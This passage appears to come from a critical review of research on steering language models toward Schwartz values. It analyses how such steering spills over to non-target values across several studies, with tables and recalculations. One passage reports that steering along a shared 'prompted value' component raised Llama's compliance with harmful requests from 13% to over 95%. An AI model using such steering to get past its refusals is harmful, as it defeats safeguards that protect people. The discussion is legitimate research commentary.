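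6. The tax for the whole system does the same with every entry in R and then divides by √10, according to the printed formula.

They also calculate how unevenly the tax falls on the ten values with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every value has the same tax.

### An example with three values

The shifts below are invented, for a model steered toward power and tested in five scenarios.

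| Scenario | Power | Achievement | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office meeting | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Local election | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Sports club | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Health fair | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Family dinner | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Average | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The gain is 0.4. Tradition falls by 0.5 per unit of gain and achievement doesn't change, so spillover seems to affect only tradition.

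Power and achievement correlate at 0.9, because achievement rises most in the scenarios where power rises most. Tradition correlates at only −0.1 with power and −0.2 with achievement. Excluding each value's correlation with itself, the tax is √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.91 for power, 0.92 for achievement and 0.22 for tradition.

Neither measure is enough by itself. The averages don't show achievement's correlation with power, and the tax barely reflects tradition, which fell in four of the five scenarios. The tax also doesn't show direction, because squaring removes the signs. If achievement had fallen most where power rose most, its correlation with power would be −0.9, but all three taxes would be unchanged.

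Shifts per unit of gain become very large when the gain is close to zero. Chen and Shen define this measure but don't report it, so their results don't show which non-target values rose or fell on average.

### The scenarios and the steering

GPT-4o-mini wrote the dataset's 264 scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work, religion and health. Each scene comes with 112 actions, one that expresses and one that suppresses each of 56 specific values, such as wealth, obedience or true friendship. Chen and Shen kept 9,002 of the resulting 29,568 items for testing. They group the 56 values into Schwartz's ten.

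Including both kinds of action is a good design choice because if steering made a model rate every action higher, the increases would roughly cancel out within each value.

Chen and Shen had 27 people check 54 of the items. These reviewers gave the actions 4.2 out of 5 for expressing the intended value, but gave the scenes only 3.0 for not pushing toward a "right" action. Some scenes may therefore leave little room for a model's values to affect its rating.

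Chen and Shen steered four models toward security and against power, hedonism and stimulation. Each steering prompt names a value, defines it and shows two, four or eight decisions that favor or reject it. The table averages the results over these three numbers of examples. Each cell gives the gain, which is positive for shifts in the intended direction, followed by the system tax.

| Model | Security | Power | Hedonism | Stimulation |
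|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.14 | −0.14 / 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.75 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.12 |

Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with different taxes. Steering toward security with two examples produced a gain of 0.08 and a tax of 0.11 in DeepSeek, compared with 0.07 and 0.15 in GPT-4o-mini. But the tax differs mostly between models. Within a model, it hardly depends on the target value, and most differences are no larger than the margin of error of 0.01 to 0.02.

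The tax also barely depends on how well the steering worked. Gemini's hedonism score moved further in the intended direction than any other score in the table, and GPT-4o-mini's stimulation score moved the wrong way, yet the tax was 0.13 in both cases. In a further test, Chen and Shen steered the models toward benevolence and universalism. The gains ranged from −0.09 to 0.34, while the tax stayed between 0.10 and 0.15.

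### Supervised and preference training

Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3 4B on one value at a time, toward security or against power, hedonism or stimulation. They used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and tested the model at several points during training. These are the results for power:

| Checkpoint | DPO: gain | DPO: tax | Supervised: gain | Supervised: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
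| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

DPO lowered power by more than 0.1 from the second checkpoint on, while supervised training barely changed it. Chen and Shen write that supervised training had a higher gain at a modest tax, which doesn't match these numbers. DPO's tax was also higher, averaging 0.135 compared with 0.118 for supervised training.

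The order reverses for stimulation, where supervised training had an average gain of 0.25 and DPO 0.08, with the same tax of 0.11. For security, both methods moved the model in the wrong direction. The results therefore don't support a general preference for either method. Prompting did about as well as DPO on power, with gains of 0.07 to 0.09, and had a lower tax of 0.10 to 0.11.

### How strong the links are

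Chen and Shen can't have used the printed formula for the system tax. The matrix R includes the correlation of each of the ten values with itself, which is always 1, so the formula could never give a system tax below 1. All the reported figures are below 0.2.

Even with them left out, the numbers don't fit. Dividing by √10 should then give a system tax about as large as the tax for a typical value. But GPT-4o-mini's system tax is only about 0.13, while a chart for GPT shows taxes of roughly 0.25 to 0.55 for individual values. Dividing by 10 makes the two agree. In that case, a typical correlation between the shifts of two values is about 0.13, ignoring its sign. If Chen and Shen did divide by √10, it is only about 0.04. Chen and Shen don't explain the calculation in the appendix, but the links are weak in both cases. Even at 0.13, the ranking of one value's shifts accounts for less than 2%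 of the variation in the other's.

Chen and Shen report no baseline without steering. They could have asked the unsteered model the same questions twice, or steered it with examples unrelated to values, and calculated the tax from those shifts. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of a tax of 0.12 comes from the steering.

The closest substitute is training that left the target value almost unchanged. At DPO's first checkpoint, power had moved by only 0.005, but the tax was already 0.122. In a separate check of three other DPO settings, the average gain was about 0.015 and the average tax ranged from 0.127 to 0.135. These results suggest that much of the tax has little to do with successful steering, although individual ratings may still have changed a lot.

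Chance might explain most of the average system tax of 0.12 in the prompting experiments, depending on how many shifts went into each correlation. The formulas compare shifts across individual actions, but the dataset labels each action for only one value, so it isn't clear how one action yields scores for all ten Schwartz values. If Chen and Shen instead matched shifts across the test set's roughly 80 scenes, ten unrelated values would typically have correlations of about 0.11 by chance, which would produce a system tax of about 0.11. If every value had a score for all 9,002 test items, chance correlations would be only about 0.01, and the links between values would be weak but real.

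Chance could produce Gini coefficients like the ones Chen and Shen take as a sign that the tax is partly concentrated on a few values. Their coefficients range from 0.07 to 0.16 in the main prompting experiments, and the reported average is 0.12. Purely random correlations of any size among ten values would give a coefficient of about 0.11.

### Whether the tax recovers the circle

Conformity, tradition and security most often had the highest taxes. These three values are neighbors on the circle, and Chen and Shen conclude from clusters like this one that their method can recover the circle just from how the values move together.

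This is weak evidence, because three values picked at random from ten would be neighbors one time in 12. High taxes in one part of the circle also depart from a perfectly circular pattern. If the values were equally spaced and their correlations followed the cosine curve, every value would have the same tax.

The same three values could keep reappearing because of an accidental pattern in the unsteered ratings, which would affect every comparison if Chen and Shen used a single set of those ratings for all the steered versions of a model. The three values don't lead simply because they contain more specific values, which would make their scores less noisy. Universalism and benevolence have nine each, but conformity has only four.

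Because the tax ignores sign, it also can't show whether opposing values fall when the target rises. The matrix R keeps the signs, and Chen and Shen display it as heatmaps. They note that strong links often connect distant values and that some links are positive and others negative. Strong links across the circle would fit Schwartz's theory if they were negative, but the paper doesn't report how sign relates to distance. One could test this relationship by correlating the 45 signed entries with the cosine prediction and then shuffling the order of the values.

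Chen and Shen also argue that steering amplifies the ratings of high-tax values more than those of other values. Their chart isn't evidence of this, because its vertical axis shows the tax itself, and values selected for a high tax will have a higher tax than the rest.

Chen and Shen's examples of individual answers are more informative. In one, families line up at a crowded health fair. Before steering, the model offered to guide them and watch their children. After steering against power, it began its answer with "I avoid stepping in or directing others" and left the families to manage on their own. According to the circle, less concern for power should go with more benevolence, but here the model became less helpful. Chen and Shen chose these examples because the answers changed a lot, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

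## Steering vectors and the order of the circle

A steering vector is a direction inside the model, so researchers can compare the vectors for different values as well as the model's answers. With prompting or training, they usually have only the answers to compare. If the model's internal representation follows the value circle, the vectors for power and achievement should point in similar directions, and those for power and universalism in roughly opposite ones. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this, and also whether steering toward one value moved the others in the order of the circle. Both results depended heavily on how they made the vectors.

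### Averaged and optimized vectors

An averaged vector for power is the average activation for answers that express power minus the average for neutral answers to the same questions. The subtraction cancels whatever the two kinds of answer have in common, such as the topic of the question, and leaves everything that tends to distinguish the power answers from the neutral ones. If the power answers also tend to mention success, the vector will partly encode success too.

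An optimized vector starts from the desired output instead. In the simplest version that Abootorabi and colleagues tested, a computer adjusts v step by step to minimize

L(v) = −Σ log P_v(c₊) − Σ log(1 − P_v(c₋))

Here P_v(c₊) is the probability that the steered model gives the answer expressing the value, and P_v(c₋) is the probability that it gives the neutral answer. The loss falls as P_v(c₊) rises and P_v(c₋) drops. The formula does not require v to resemble the activations that texts about power normally produce.

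Suppose a layer had only two activations, x and y, and the model gave the answer expressing the value whenever x + y was high. If texts about power raise x by 2 and texts about stimulation raise y by 2, the averaged vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles. Optimization could arrive at (1, 1) for both values, because that raises the sum just as much. The optimized vectors would steer as well as the averaged ones, but they would be identical for power and stimulation.

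Real layers have thousands of activations, which leaves far more room for such alternatives. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on two models and five traits in which vectors with clearly different directions had the same effect on behavior. A vector that makes a model talk more about power therefore doesn't have to represent power. This is also true of averaged vectors, so it helps to compare the vectors for different values as well as check that each one works.

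### The data and the seven methods

Abootorabi and colleagues built a set of 26,428 items for the 20-value list. Nearly all come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had already labeled with values. The team turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the neutral answer. The team checked 100 of these neutral answers by hand and found 89 valid.

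The "neutral" answers are only loosely neutral, because most of the instructions for writing them asked for an objection, for example that a proposal costs too much or has failed elsewhere. The pairs therefore also contrast supporting a proposal with opposing it. This contrast is much the same for all 20 values, so subtracting the average of the 20 vectors before the comparison with the circle should remove most of it.

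It could still affect optimized vectors. One way to minimize the loss is to make the model favor supportive answers whatever the value. The 20 optimized vectors would then be mostly the same, and subtracting their average would leave little but noise. Comparing the optimized vectors before the subtraction would show whether this happened.

Four of the seven methods derive the push from the activations of the example answers:

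- **CAA** (contrastive activation addition) adds the averaged vector.
- **SAS** first uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then averages the differences between those features and drops any that both kinds of answer share.
- **SphericalSteer** rotates the activations toward the averaged direction without changing their overall size.
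- **ODESteer** trains a classifier to separate the two kinds of answer and moves the activations in small steps toward the side that expresses the value.

The other three start from the output:

- **OPT** minimizes the loss above.
- **BiPO** uses a preference loss similar to DPO's and trains the vector to have the opposite effect when subtracted.
- **COLD-Steer** estimates how the activations would change if the model took one small training step toward the desired answers.

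Because some of these methods don't simply add a vector, the researchers measured the average change each one makes to the activations and treated that as its vector.

### How closely the vectors follow the circle

The first three columns of numbers show the rank correlation between the similarity of the vectors and the similarity the circle predicts. The last two show how many percentage points more often the steered base models chose the answer expressing the target value.

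| Method | Qwen3.5 9B, base | Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
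| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

The last row uses the model's average activation for the answers that express each value, without subtracting the neutral answers. These activations follow the circle slightly. The three methods based on averages follow it much more closely, while the three output-based methods hardly follow it.

ODESteer is in between, perhaps because a classifier needs only the features that best separate the two kinds of answer. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* describes a similar contrast. Classifiers recognized values almost perfectly, but the directions they learned steered less well than averaged differences.

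Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. People's questionnaire answers don't fit an evenly spaced circle perfectly either, so the same calculation on human data would be a better benchmark than a perfect correlation.

Vectors could also reach a correlation of 0.5 without forming a circle. By my calculation, vectors that formed four separate blocks of five values would correlate at about 0.80 with the circle's predictions, and noise could easily lower that to 0.5.

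One result does favor the circle over blocks. Abootorabi and colleagues also compared the vectors with a simple hierarchy, which only distinguishes whether two values belong to the same family, the same higher-order group, unrelated groups or opposing groups. If the vectors formed blocks, the hierarchy should fit better than the circle, but it fitted worse for all three methods based on averages. For SAS on Qwen, for example, the hierarchy scored 0.39 and the circle 0.51. However, this result depends on how the team sorted the values into families.

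### Whether the vectors steer equally well

Abootorabi and colleagues argue that output-based methods find shortcuts, because they steer about as well as the others without following the circle. The gains on Qwen were similar, except for COLD-Steer's. But on Llama, the three methods based on averages gained about 18 to 20 points, while the output-based methods gained only 6 to 7.5, so the output-based vectors for Llama may just be poor. A small gain doesn't rule out a circular order, though, since ODESteer gained only 6.6 points on Llama and still had a correlation of 0.31.

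The test is narrow because the model only had to choose between two ready-made answers, written in the same way as those used to build the vectors. Nie and colleagues found that steering vectors moved models' verdicts on Reddit quarrels by about one point at most. Their vectors and models were different, but their result is a reason not to expect a gain of 10 or 20 points in other settings.

### Model size, model family and instruction tuning

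The fit with the circle improves with size within each model family. These are the correlations for CAA on base models:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.30, 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 |

SphericalSteer shows the same trend in both Qwen families. The unsteered activations don't improve steadily, so the trend seems to come from the contrast between answers that express a value and answers that don't. Larger models may represent this contrast in a more orderly way.

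Size matters less when comparing models from different families. The Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters follows the circle more closely than the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that newer families generally do better. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they report 0.46 for Qwen3.5, 0.37 for Llama 3.1, 0.32 for Mistral and 0.20 for Falcon.

I don't think the evidence supports this. The paper's comparison of methods gives 0.50 for the same Llama model with the same method, which would put it ahead of the much newer Qwen3.5. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two figures. Gemma 4 31B is also newer and larger than Gemma 3 12B but scores slightly lower, at 0.38.

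Instruction tuning weakened the fit for every method, but the team tested this on only one model. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA. SAS better preserved the broad opposition between groups. With SAS, the average similarity of values in the same family exceeded that of values in opposing groups by 0.40 in the base model and 0.39 after tuning. With CAA, this gap fell from 0.39 to 0.26.

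The weaker order matters because most people use instruction-tuned models. The researchers measured spillover only in the answers of base models, so their results don't show whether tuning also makes the spillover less circular.

### Arguments that express several values

Two vectors can be similar just because the same arguments serve as examples of both values. In this dataset, 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 items, so each argument appears under at least 2.7 values on average.

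Abootorabi and colleagues rebuilt their vectors from three other sets of examples. These are the correlations for Qwen:

| Method | Original | New sample | Paraphrased | More single-label examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

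The output-based methods stayed below 0.10 in all three new sets. The paraphrasing check is especially useful because one language model rewrote both kinds of answer, which should remove most of the difference between human and machine writing. The new sample partly overlaps with the original one. The researchers describe it as 200 new examples per value, but the dataset contains only 296 items for hedonism and 336 for interpersonal conformity, too few for two separate sets of 200.

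The set with more single-label examples lowered the correlations most, by 0.20 for SAS and 0.14 for CAA. On Llama, the drops were 0.09 and 0.07. Only about half of this set had a single label, so removing all the shared labels might lower the correlations further.

Abootorabi and colleagues note that the correlation for the unsteered activations also fell, and attribute the drop partly to the different mix of examples. But those activations come from the same arguments, so shared labels would inflate their correlation too. It would be more direct to count how often each pair of values appears on the same argument, then test whether the circle still predicts the similarity of the vectors after controlling for those counts.

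### What happened to the other values

For the second test, Abootorabi and colleagues built a transfer matrix for each base model. The table shows how consistently the average change fell with distance around the circle. A score of 1 means it fell at every step.

| Methods | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Based on activations | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Based on the output | 0.08 to 0.20 | Below 0 |

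The highest scores are strong evidence that the spillover follows distance around the circle, at least on average. The lowest scores in the top row could be due to chance, because each is based on only ten averages. The negative scores on Llama would mean that distant values tended to gain more than nearby ones, a pattern the researchers call inverted. But the output-based vectors steered Llama so weakly that noise could account for much of this pattern.

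The study reports only summary scores based on changes relative to the average, so it doesn't show whether steering toward power made either model choose benevolent answers less often than before.

Shared labels are a problem here too, because an argument labeled with both power and achievement could help build the achievement vector and later serve as a test question for power. The paper doesn't mention excluding such overlaps, and the researchers didn't repeat this test with more single-label examples. Some of the spillover between neighboring values may therefore come from test answers that express both.

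Abootorabi and colleagues also asked what predicts a circular pattern in the answers. Across seven methods and two models, the fit of the vectors correlated at 0.84 with the study's main transfer score, compared with 0.78 for the gain in the target value. The gap between the two correlations was larger, at 0.18, for a score based on the hierarchy.

With 14 data points, a difference of 0.06 is far too small to matter, and even 0.18 is uncertain. The activation-based methods also do better on both the fit and the transfer scores, so anything else that distinguishes them from the output-based methods would also predict transfer. A more informative test would check whether the fit still predicts transfer among the activation-based methods alone.

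Other methods of mapping a model's values give less human-like results. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) infers which values influence which others from questionnaire answers that models gave while playing different roles. The resulting network differed substantially from human value systems, even in models with alignment training.

### Prompted and unprompted values

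The arguments in these experiments came from people and another language model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* instead uses a model's own responses, which makes it possible to test whether the circle appears only when a prompt tells the model to hold a value.

The researchers collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. They had instruction-tuned models answer the questions without a system prompt, and again with a prompt to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response expressed the value. For each value, the researchers subtracted the average activation for responses that didn't express it from the average for those that did. They did this separately for unprompted and prompted responses, which gave two vectors per value.

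The two vectors for each value were similar but far from identical, so the researchers split each pair into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the vectors have the same length, the shared axis points halfway between them. The difference axis is at right angles to it and runs from one vector toward the other. If one vector is longer, the shared axis lies closer to it.

In Qwen2.5 7B, a two-dimensional map of the ten shared axes captures 72.5% of the variation between them, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions. The values therefore differ mainly along two dimensions, and on the map they cluster by higher-order group.

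The table shows how well the map fits the circle, measured as the share of the variation in the values' positions that the circle explains. A share of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The shared axes scored higher than the average of the shuffled orders in all three models, but clearly higher than random directions in only one. Scores also vary a lot from one shuffle to another. If each score comes from one map, I estimate that ten randomly placed values would reach 0.29 about one time in eight, and 0.24 or 0.25 about one time in five.

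Rozen and colleagues' value anchoring would score 0.77 to 0.90 on the same kind of measure, although they compared their maps with human data instead of an ideal circle. With only the four higher-order groups, the shared axes score 0.60 to 0.71, but random directions score 0.53 to 0.56. The evidence for a fine circular order in these axes is therefore weak.

### Why the difference axes show no circle

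The difference axes didn't form a circle on their map. A likely reason is that prompting adds much the same component for every value, and a shared component can't determine where each value belongs on a circle. When the researchers subtracted each unprompted vector from the prompted one, the ten results pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48.

This common component seems to make models follow instructions more closely. The researchers tested it on harmful requests, using nine system prompts that encouraged Llama to comply. Without steering, at least one of the nine prompts worked for 13% of the requests in one benchmark. Steering along the common component raised this to above 95%.

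A prompt to hold one value may therefore cause two kinds of spillover. The first comes from how the model represents the value and could follow the order of the circle. The second comes from increased compliance and would be similar whatever the value. A similar effect might explain why all 25 demographic profiles in Han and colleagues' study lowered GPT-4o's benevolence score, although nobody has tested this.

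The researchers compared their vectors with an existing altruism vector, which other researchers had built from prompts describing that trait. The similarity was 0.03 for the unprompted power vector and 0.23 for the prompted one. Power should conflict with altruism, so the increase probably comes from what prompted vectors have in common.

The overlap between the two vectors has a large effect on the target value. In Qwen2.5 7B, the unprompted vector raised the target's questionnaire rating by 1.86 points on average, but by only 0.23 after the researchers removed its overlap with the prompted vector. Removing the overlap reduced the prompted vector's effect from 2.44 to 1.31 points. The researchers didn't report what happened to the other nine values, so these experiments don't test spillover directly.

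The examples used to build these vectors also overlap. A response about a promotion that expresses both achievement and power, for instance, can count toward both vectors. The circle may therefore partly reflect which values tend to appear together in the model's responses. But some of this overlap occurs in responses the model gives without any value prompt. If circular spillover comes from those responses, it wouldn't depend on telling the model to play a certain kind of person.

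### Shared words and neurons

Calculating which words a vector makes more probable is one way to see what it contains. In Qwen2.5 7B, the prompted vectors for power and achievement both make "leadership", "strategic", "leverage" and "ambitious" more probable. Those for universalism and benevolence both do the same for "compassion", "empathy", "kindness" and "caring". A model steered with either vector in a pair would probably sound as if it also held the neighboring value.

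The words that the vectors suppress are mostly brand names and fragments of code, so opposing values are harder to see in them. An exception is conformity, whose vectors suppress the Chinese words for innovation, excitement, liberation and imagination. This fits conformity's conflict with self-direction and stimulation.

The neurons don't match the circle as closely. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* lists the same three neurons in Qwen2.5 7B as the main shared neurons for power and conformity. According to automated descriptions, one responds to language about safety and approval, one to criticism, and one to intervals such as "daily" or "monthly". The ranking doesn't account for whether a neuron raises or lowers a value, so strengthening these three could move power and conformity in the same direction or in opposite directions. The values are two steps apart on the ten-value circle,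 so the theory predicts only a small joint rise.

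## Spillover that does not follow the circle

Steering can also raise values that have little to do with the target, and even values opposed to it. The clearest evidence comes from tests of ConVA (controlled value vector activation), a method for steering a model toward one of Schwartz's ten values.

### How ConVA works

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of short texts for each value. The texts in a pair share a setting and sentence structure, but the characters act on the value in one and against it in the other. They then trained a linear classifier on a layer's activations to distinguish the two kinds of text. The direction the classifier uses to separate them is the value vector, v.

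While the model runs, ConVA adds just enough of v to bring the classifier's probability that the value is present up to a threshold, P₀. The amount is

ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w·a − b) / |w|

where a stands for the current activations, and w and b are the classifier's weights and offset. If the probability is already above P₀, ConVA adds nothing. It therefore pushes hardest when the text expresses the target value least. To protect the model's general abilities, a second classifier, the gate, switches the steering off for prompts unrelated to the value.

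In Llama 2 7B, vectors for values in the same higher-order group tended to be similar, as the circle predicts. But some opposing values, including security and self-direction, had similar vectors too. Self-direction also rose when Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o toward security.

Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that models understand some values differently from people. The vectors may also share a component, possibly a general contrast between good and bad, since the paper doesn't mention subtracting their average before comparing them. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that models' ratings of economic value partly track their moral ratings, with a correlation of 0.73 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.53 in the larger Qwen3 235B.

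### Measuring value leakage

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, use *value leakage* to mean an unintended increase in a non-target value. They asked steered models 100 open-ended questions per value, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer prioritized that value.

Write S₀(j) for the percentage of the unsteered model's answers that favor value j, and Sᵢ(j) for the percentage after steering toward value i. Then

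leakage from i to j = max(Sᵢ(j) − S₀(j), 0)

leakage ratio = leakage from i to j / (Sⱼ(j) − S₀(j))

The ratio is the unintended rise in j divided by the rise from steering toward j directly. For example, the unsteered Llama 3 8B favored achievement in 6% of its answers, and steering toward achievement with ConVA raised this to 28%, a gain of 22 points. If steering toward security raised achievement by 11 points, the ratio would be 0.5.

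Decreases count as zero, so random variation alone produces leakage. If half the values rose by 4 points and half fell by 4, the average leakage would be 2 points, although the average change would be zero. The ratio also becomes very large when the gain is small, as does Chen and Shen's shift per unit of gain.

### Steering toward achievement

Yang and colleagues report that steering Llama 3 8B toward achievement with ConVA raised power and stimulation, as well as values from other higher-order groups. These are the leakage ratios:

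| Value | Steps from achievement | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 | 0.20 |
| Hedonism | 1 | 2.50 |
| Stimulation | 2 | 0.12 |
| Security | 2 | 0.38 |
| Self-direction | 3 | 0.29 |
| Conformity | 3 | 0.00 |
| Universalism | 4 | 0.00 |
| Tradition | 4 | 0.10 |
| Benevolence | 5 | 0.67 |

Steering toward achievement raised benevolence, its exact opposite, two thirds as much as steering toward benevolence itself did. Steering toward benevolence also raised achievement, by 0.74 times as much as when achievement was the target. The theory predicts a fall in both cases.

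The figure for hedonism makes the spillover look larger than it is. Its ratios are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests that ConVA raised hedonism by only about 6 points when targeting it. A ratio of 2.50 would then mean a rise of about 15 points.

### Leakage between groups

The same study introduces another method, NeVA, which edits neurons. NeVA also trains a classifier for each value, then selects the neurons, usually 3% of those in the chosen layers, whose outputs point most strongly along or against the classifier's direction. While the model runs, NeVA strengthens or weakens their activations, usually by 90%.

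The next table shows where the leakage into each higher-order group came from. Each cell gives the share for ConVA, then for NeVA, and each row adds up to about 1 for each method.

| Group that rose | Steering toward openness | Toward self-enhancement | Toward self-transcendence | Toward conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.34 / 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.11 |
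| Self-enhancement | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.11 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.61 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| Conservation | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.57 |

With ConVA, leakage into a group comes almost equally from steering in each of the four groups, with shares from 0.18 to 0.34. An even split would be only roughly 0.25 because the groups contain different numbers of values. With NeVA, 0.57 to 0.63 of the leakage comes from steering within the same group. NeVA's average leakage ratio is also lower, at 0.402 compared with 0.673 for ConVA.

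However, this table doesn't match the paper's ratios for individual pairs of values. In the group table, 29% of ConVA's leakage into conservation came from steering toward self-transcendence. But in the pairwise results for Llama 3 8B, steering toward universalism or benevolence never raised conformity, tradition or security. For NeVA, 61% of the leakage into self-transcendence came from within that group in the group table, but only about a fifth did in the pairwise results. The paper doesn't name the model behind the group table, so the two sets of results may come from different models.

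The pairwise ratios also allow a more direct test of the circle. These are the averages by distance:

| Distance from the target | ConVA | NeVA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (adjacent) | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 2 steps | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 3 steps | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 steps | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 5 steps (opposing) | 0.66 | 0.22 |

NeVA's leakage mostly declines with distance, as expected from the circle, while ConVA's falls and then rises again. The largest ConVA ratios are for hedonism, conformity and tradition. When these three are excluded as measured values, ConVA's averages all lie between 0.24 and 0.44, and opposing values (0.41) rise nearly as much as adjacent ones (0.44). So the pairwise results also show diffuse spillover for ConVA, though they differ from the group table in the details.

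ConVA's average ratio is higher than NeVA's because of the same three values. Without them, the averages are 0.36 for ConVA and 0.38 for NeVA. The pairwise ratios for ConVA average 0.58 overall, not the reported 0.673.

ConVA's leakage may be so diffuse because ConVA steers harder when a prompt is less related to the target value. For example, it steers especially hard toward achievement when the model answers a question about helping a friend move. The gate should limit this, but Yang and colleagues removed it so that the steering would apply to every prompt. NeVA only rescales existing activations, so it has less effect where the selected neurons are barely active.

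### When one-sided answers count as values

The scoring could also make unrelated values rise together. The judge is instructed to reject any answer that shows signs of weighing pros and cons. Llama 3 8B often answers with a balanced list, which helps explain why only 6% of its answers counted as favoring achievement.

The example questions in the paper are also phrased so that a simple yes favors the value being tested. One asks whether Ava should choose a celebrity chef's cooking class over a community workshop, and a yes counts toward hedonism. If steering made the model more willing to say yes without listing drawbacks, its scores for all ten values would rise.

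Some of ConVA's results fit this explanation. Steering toward seven different values raised stimulation by the same ratio, 0.75. Steering toward stimulation, tradition or security raised conformity by a ratio of 3.25 in each case. Specific links between values are unlikely to produce identical numbers, although an error in the data might also explain them.

A push of similar strength in a random direction would help test this. Yang and colleagues ran a similar control for NeVA and found that editing random neurons left the target values close to their unsteered scores. They report no such control for ConVA.

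The judge may have added errors beyond the usual confusion between neighboring values. The sample prompt for judging achievement also mentions "a strong preference for security", apparently left over from another prompt. This could explain why steering toward security with ConVA raised achievement slightly more than steering toward achievement did.

### How the same results can look circular and diffuse

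Abootorabi and colleagues found the circular spillover in their transfer matrix after removing its row and column averages. The leakage measure includes the general shifts those averages capture but discards decreases.

The invented results below show how much this matters. Steering toward power raises the other nine values by 10 points on average.

| Value | Steps from power | Change in points | Share of all leakage | Change minus the average |
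|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | +14 | 16% | +4 |
| Security | 1 | +14 | 16% | +4 |
| Hedonism | 2 | +12 | 13% | +2 |
| Conformity | 2 | +12 | 13% | +2 |
| Stimulation | 3 | +9 | 10% | −1 |
| Tradition | 3 | +9 | 10% | −1 |
| Self-direction | 4 | +7 | 8% | −3 |
| Benevolence | 4 | +7 | 8% | −3 |
| Universalism | 5 | +6 | 7% | −4 |

The spillover looks diffuse when measured as leakage, because every value rises and the shares are not far from the 11% of an even split. Subtracting the average leaves changes that follow the cosine prediction, with a correlation above 0.99. Universalism fell only relative to the other values, since it rose by less than the average.

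NeVA's results resemble this example, with increases in many values but larger ones near the target, whereas ConVA's results do not. Each value appears equally often at every distance, so subtracting the averages for targets and measured values would lower all five distance averages equally. In ConVA's results, opposing values would still rise more than values three steps from the target. Discarding the decreases could hide part of a circular pattern, but the steering method, the model and the test may also matter.

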